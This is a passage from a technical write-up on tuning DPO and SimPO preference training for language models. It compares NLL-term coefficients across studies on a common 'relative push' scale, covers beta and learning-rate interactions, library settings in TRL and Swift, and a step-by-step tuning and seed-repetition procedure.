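| DPO with NLL term, coefficient 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The gain from the NLL term is small, at 1.8 points, and the raw win rate did not change. Yuan and colleagues also chose the coefficient on the same benchmark they used to report its results. If five equally good runs differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would beat the average by about 1.7 points, nearly the whole gain. The paper gives scores only for a coefficient of 0.03, so how much worse 0.3 or 0.5 would score is unknown.

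Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), proposed by Yuan and colleagues, changes how the loss uses the reference model. In many pairs, the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. DPO measures improvement relative to the reference model, so a pair can lose weight while the model being trained still ranks the rejected response higher. Suppose the chosen response starts 100 nats below the rejected one and training narrows the gap to 20. With beta at 0.01, DPO's weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to 0.31. HyPO sets the reference gap to zero for pairs where the reference model ranks the rejected response higher, which gives a weight of 0.55 in this example, and leaves all other pairs unchanged. This affects about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs even when the reference model has already been trained with SimPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO also gives more weight to mislabelled pairs.

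The sweep stopped at 0.5 because the weighted NLL loss was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, and it was meant to be a regulariser, not the main training signal. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so with a coefficient of 0.5 the unweighted NLL would be about 1.4. That is a plausible average per token, but the NLL summed over a whole response would be in the hundreds. The code must therefore average over tokens, although the published formula is a sum.

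The size of a loss is also a poor guide to its influence on training, which depends on the gradient. For a 200-token response, an averaged NLL term with a coefficient of 0.5 gives the gradient of the chosen log-probability a weight of 0.0025. DPO initially gives it a weight of half of beta, or 0.005 at a beta of 0.01. (The sweep probably used this beta, since its DPO scores match those of a run that did.) So at the ceiling, the two losses are equal, but the NLL term's gradient weight is half of DPO's. At a beta of 0.1, it would be only a twentieth of DPO's.

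### Published settings on a common scale

The last column of the next table gives the NLL term's initial push on the chosen response as a percentage of the preference loss's push, assuming 200-token responses. For DPO, this ratio is 2α/(β · length) with an averaged NLL term and 2α/β with a summed one.

| Study and base model | Task | Beta | NLL coefficient | NLL term | Values tried | Relative push |
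|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (2024), Llama-2-70B-Chat | School mathematics | 0.1 | 1 | Averaged | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues (2024), fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Chat | 0.01 | 0.00005 | Summed | Chosen on held-out data | 1% |
| Liu and colleagues (2024), fine-tuned Gemma-7B | Chat | 0.05 | 0.00025 | Summed | Chosen on held-out data | 1% |
| Chen and colleagues (2024), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO loss | Chat | 2.5 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Averaged | All combinations of three betas and three coefficients | 2% to 40% |
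| Yuan and colleagues (2026), fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Chat | 0.01 | 0.03 | Averaged | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 3% |

The rows for Liu and colleagues are based on the assumptions that the "eta" in their list of settings is a misprint for beta and that their code follows the weighting in their theory. The row for Chen and colleagues shows the range they searched, and its last column does not account for SimPO's target margin.

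Pang and colleagues used a coefficient 33 times that of Yuan and colleagues, but its relative push is only about three times as strong because the two studies used different betas. Both studies also tried a coefficient of 0.5, which gives a relative push of 5% in Pang and colleagues' setting and 50% in Yuan and colleagues'. A developer who copied the best coefficient from one setting to the other would make the term ten times too strong or too weak, even before accounting for differences between the models.

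Some recipes, such as those of *Atla Selene Mini* and of Wang and colleagues, cannot be placed on this scale from their coefficients alone.

The same problem arises with penalties other than the NLL term. For the 2026 method that penalises the reference model's most likely answer, Sun compared three forms of penalty on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of them, SimNPO and NPO, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score above plain DPO's. The best coefficient was 1.0 for SimNPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, and 0.01 for NPO, which uses the log-ratio of the whole response. If the penalised answer has 200 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, the initial weight on its gradient is 0.0067 with SimNPO and 0.01 with NPO, so the two penalties start at nearly the same strength even though their coefficients differ by a factor of 100.

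### Library options

In the current version of TRL, a developer lists the losses by name, using "sigmoid" for ordinary DPO and "sft" for the NLL of the chosen response, and can give each a weight. If the developer gives no weights, all losses count equally, so the NLL term has a coefficient of 1.

Hugging Face's example is Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), a recipe for models that handle images and text. It combines DPO at a weight of 0.8, the NLL term at 1.0, and a third loss at 0.2 that trains the model to classify single responses as good or bad. Relative to DPO, the NLL coefficient is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Ignoring the third loss, at a beta of 0.1 and 200 tokens, this gives a relative push of 12.5% if the NLL term is averaged over tokens and 2,500% if it is summed.

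TRL also offers "sigmoid_norm", a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens. As with the similar setting in NVIDIA's library, switching to it makes any NLL term stronger relative to the preference loss unless the user raises beta to match.

Swift, another training library, has a setting, "rpo_alpha", that adds a supervised loss to DPO to make training more stable. Its documentation also recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO. A developer who does both uses the same responses three times, in the fine-tuning, in the DPO loss and in the added supervised loss. In the mathematics experiments, the benefit of the added supervised loss varied a great deal.

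### How beta and learning rate interact

Beta affects both the relative push and the size of every DPO update. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separates two roles of beta. Beta determines how large the log-ratio gap d must become before a pair loses its influence, which Kruzhilov calls the preference scale. It also multiplies the gradient, so under plain gradient descent lowering beta has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

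When developers lower beta to let a model move further from its reference, they usually have the first role in mind. Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate of 0.0002. The table shows part of the sweep, with KL in nats per token.

| Beta | KL from the reference | Average log-ratio gap, nats |
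|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

The model moved furthest at a beta of about 0.0025 and stayed close to the reference at both ends. To explain the peak, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once β · σ(−βd) falls to some small tolerance τ. Solving for d gives

d = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

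If beta is below 2τ, the gradient starts under the tolerance and the model hardly changes. The gap is largest when beta is about 4.6τ and shrinks again above that. A tolerance of 0.0006 puts the peak at a beta of 0.00275, as in the sweep, but Kruzhilov estimated the tolerance from this same sweep, so the rise and fall of the gap is better evidence for this explanation than the location of the peak.

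Most developers use AdamW, a version of Adam, and are unlikely to see the left half of this curve, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor such as beta. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are tiny compared with a stabilising constant in Adam's formula. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this happens at betas around 10⁻⁵ for one model and below 10⁻⁶ for another, both far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2.

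Beta affects the balance between DPO and an NLL term even under Adam. Adam can remove a factor common to the whole gradient, but beta multiplies only the DPO part. At a fixed alpha, halving beta therefore doubles the NLL gradient relative to the DPO gradient at the first step, so a sweep over beta also changes the balance between the two terms. Keeping alpha divided by beta constant avoids this at the start of training, and the NLL part then overtakes the DPO part at the same reward difference whatever the value of beta. This follows from the gradient formula, and Kruzhilov's experiments did not include an NLL term.

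### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on beta and the gap d only through their product. A gap of 100 nats at a beta of 0.01 and a gap of 50 nats at a beta of 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has moved twice as far.

Kruzhilov found pairs of real runs like this by halving the learning rate whenever beta doubled. The table compares two settings for Qwen3-4B-Instruct after six epochs on UltraFeedback, averaged over four seeds. The AlpacaEval judge was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

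| | Beta 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | Beta 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on held-out pairs | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL from the reference, nats per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, strict, by prompt | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The loss alone did not distinguish these runs, although one had about three times the KL and a win rate 14 points lower. In a similar comparison on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the held-out losses did differ, by up to 0.03, before converging.

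In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues tried betas of 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO and kept the setting with the lowest validation loss. Losses computed with different betas are on different scales, so the model with the lower loss is not necessarily better.

Training length adds to the problem because the model can keep changing after the held-out loss has nearly levelled off. Over the last three epochs of the run with beta at 0.01, the held-out loss fell only from 0.526 to 0.521, while KL rose by 27%.

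Kruzhilov proposes subtracting log 2 from the DPO loss and dividing the result by beta. This doesn't change which model is optimal, but the loss tracks d more directly and its gradient is no longer multiplied by beta. Benchmark scores did not differ significantly across eight pairs of runs with matched learning rates, as one would expect if the change only makes training easier to monitor and tune. If an NLL term is added to the divided loss, its coefficient also has to be divided by beta to keep the same relative weight. At a beta of 0.01, the coefficient of 0.03 from the 2026 sweep becomes 3.

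These experiments used models of about 3 or 4 billion parameters with LoRA, and the main sweeps used plain gradient descent. Losses at different betas are not comparable for any model, because this follows from the formula. The size of the gap in win rate may differ in other setups.

### Why SimPO needs different ranges

Yuan and colleagues tried beta values of 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO but 2 and 10 for SimPO. Most of the difference arises because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, while SimPO averages them. If both responses have 200 tokens, averaging makes the gap between their log-probabilities 200 times smaller, so a beta of 2 in SimPO corresponds to 0.01 in DPO.

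Because SimPO has no reference model, its pairs start with different weights, whereas DPO's all start with the same weight. Suppose the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.3 below the rejected one's in one pair and 0.3 above it in another. Ignoring the target margin, their initial weights are 0.65 and 0.35 at a beta of 2. At a beta of 10, they are 0.95 and 0.05. Raising beta in SimPO therefore concentrates the first update on pairs that the starting model ranks in the wrong order, and their number depends on the base model and the data.

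SimPO's target margin, γ, is defined in two ways. Kruzhilov writes the quantity inside σ as βm − γ, where m is the gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, while Sun writes it as β(m − γ). With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, the target gap is 0.05 nats per token under Kruzhilov's definition and 0.5 under Sun's. To reach it, a typical chosen token would have to be 5% more probable than a typical rejected one in the first case and 65% more probable in the second.

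When SimPO is combined with an averaged NLL term, the strength of that term relative to the preference loss does not depend on response length. It equals 2α/β when the chosen and rejected responses have the same average log-probability. The usual coefficients for SimPO can therefore be compared with one another more safely than those for DPO, as long as the betas are known.

### A tuning procedure

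The first step is to find out what the software averages and calculate the relative push for the typical response length in the data. This requires no experiment.

The next step is to decide what to record. The DPO loss and the margin are not enough, as the paired UltraFeedback runs and the earlier mathematics experiments both show. A developer should also record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs, the KL divergence on the model's own samples, and the length of its answers. Experiments support recording all of these except answer length, which is a precaution against judges that favour long answers. Perplexity on unrelated text is also worth recording because it takes little compute, though this too is a judgement, since few studies have measured it. TRL logs the log-probabilities, the implicit rewards and the entropy of the model's predictions, but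 not KL, which needs a separate calculation. TRL's margin includes beta, so developers have to divide it by beta before comparing runs at different betas.

I would vary the learning rate first, with beta fixed and no NLL term, because a likelihood term can appear helpful when it is only repairing the damage from too high a rate. This order is my judgement, but there is good evidence that the learning rate matters. For example, plain DPO collapsed at 10⁻⁶ in experiments by Xiong and colleagues. For full training of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Yuan and colleagues searched 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. For LoRA and similar adapters, Hugging Face suggests about 10⁻⁵.

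The next step is to tune beta over two or three values, with a small learning-rate search at each. Kruzhilov's results support tuning beta and the learning rate together, particularly with plain gradient descent.

Only then is it worth adding the NLL term, and the search should include a coefficient of zero. Relative pushes of 1%, 10% and 50% cover most of the published range. For 200-token responses and an averaged term, they correspond to these coefficients:

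| Relative push | Alpha at beta 0.01 | Alpha at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 |

No experiment has tested this exact grid. Its advantage over a fixed list of coefficients is that its values mean the same thing at each beta. The same approach works for other remedies if the developer first converts each remedy's coefficients into a weight on the chosen or rejected gradient.

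I would save several checkpoints from each run, including some from the first half, and choose between them by scoring them on the intended task with prompts that are not in the final benchmark. The summarisation runs of Nguyen and colleagues often peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, so choosing the last checkpoint by default is risky. If several checkpoints score about the same, I would take the one with the lowest KL and the best results on general tests, though this is a judgement about which risks to avoid.

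Kruzhilov also reports a loss computed with beta fixed at 1 and without the reference model, so that runs at different betas can be compared. This loss is useful for monitoring but not for choosing a model. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, it was lowest at about the same betas where KL was highest, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have meant choosing one that had moved about as far from the reference model as any in the sweep.

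The winning setting then needs repeating with other seeds, alongside the best setting without the remedy. In Kruzhilov's repeated DPO runs with the same settings, the length-controlled win rate had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.4 points. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, which falls to 1.6 with three seeds per setting. The 1.8-point gain in the NLL sweep could therefore easily be noise. The need for repetition is well supported, but three seeds is a compromise to limit the number of training runs.

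Coefficients need to be searched for again with each new base model, though a partial search is sometimes enough. Im and colleagues chose settings for probability conservation that differed by a factor of four between Llama and Mistral. Sun's results allow a more direct test, because the runs on each of two models include the other model's best settings.

| Base model | DPO | Other model's best settings | Own best settings |
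|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.8 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 66.9 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 scores. Borrowed settings scored 1.0 and 1.9 points lower than tuned ones, which is within the noise of single runs, and still beat DPO on both models. Changing the penalty weight by a factor of two made little difference in these runs. Carrying over the decision whether to use a remedy is riskier than carrying over its coefficient, since the same NLL term helped Llama and hurt Mistral on pairs ranked by the same judge. For a new model, I would first compare the old setting with a coefficient of zero and run the full search only if the old setting scores lower or the two are too close to tell apart. I would also recalculate the relative push if the response length, the source of the chosen responses or the library's averaging changes, even if the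 base model stays the same.
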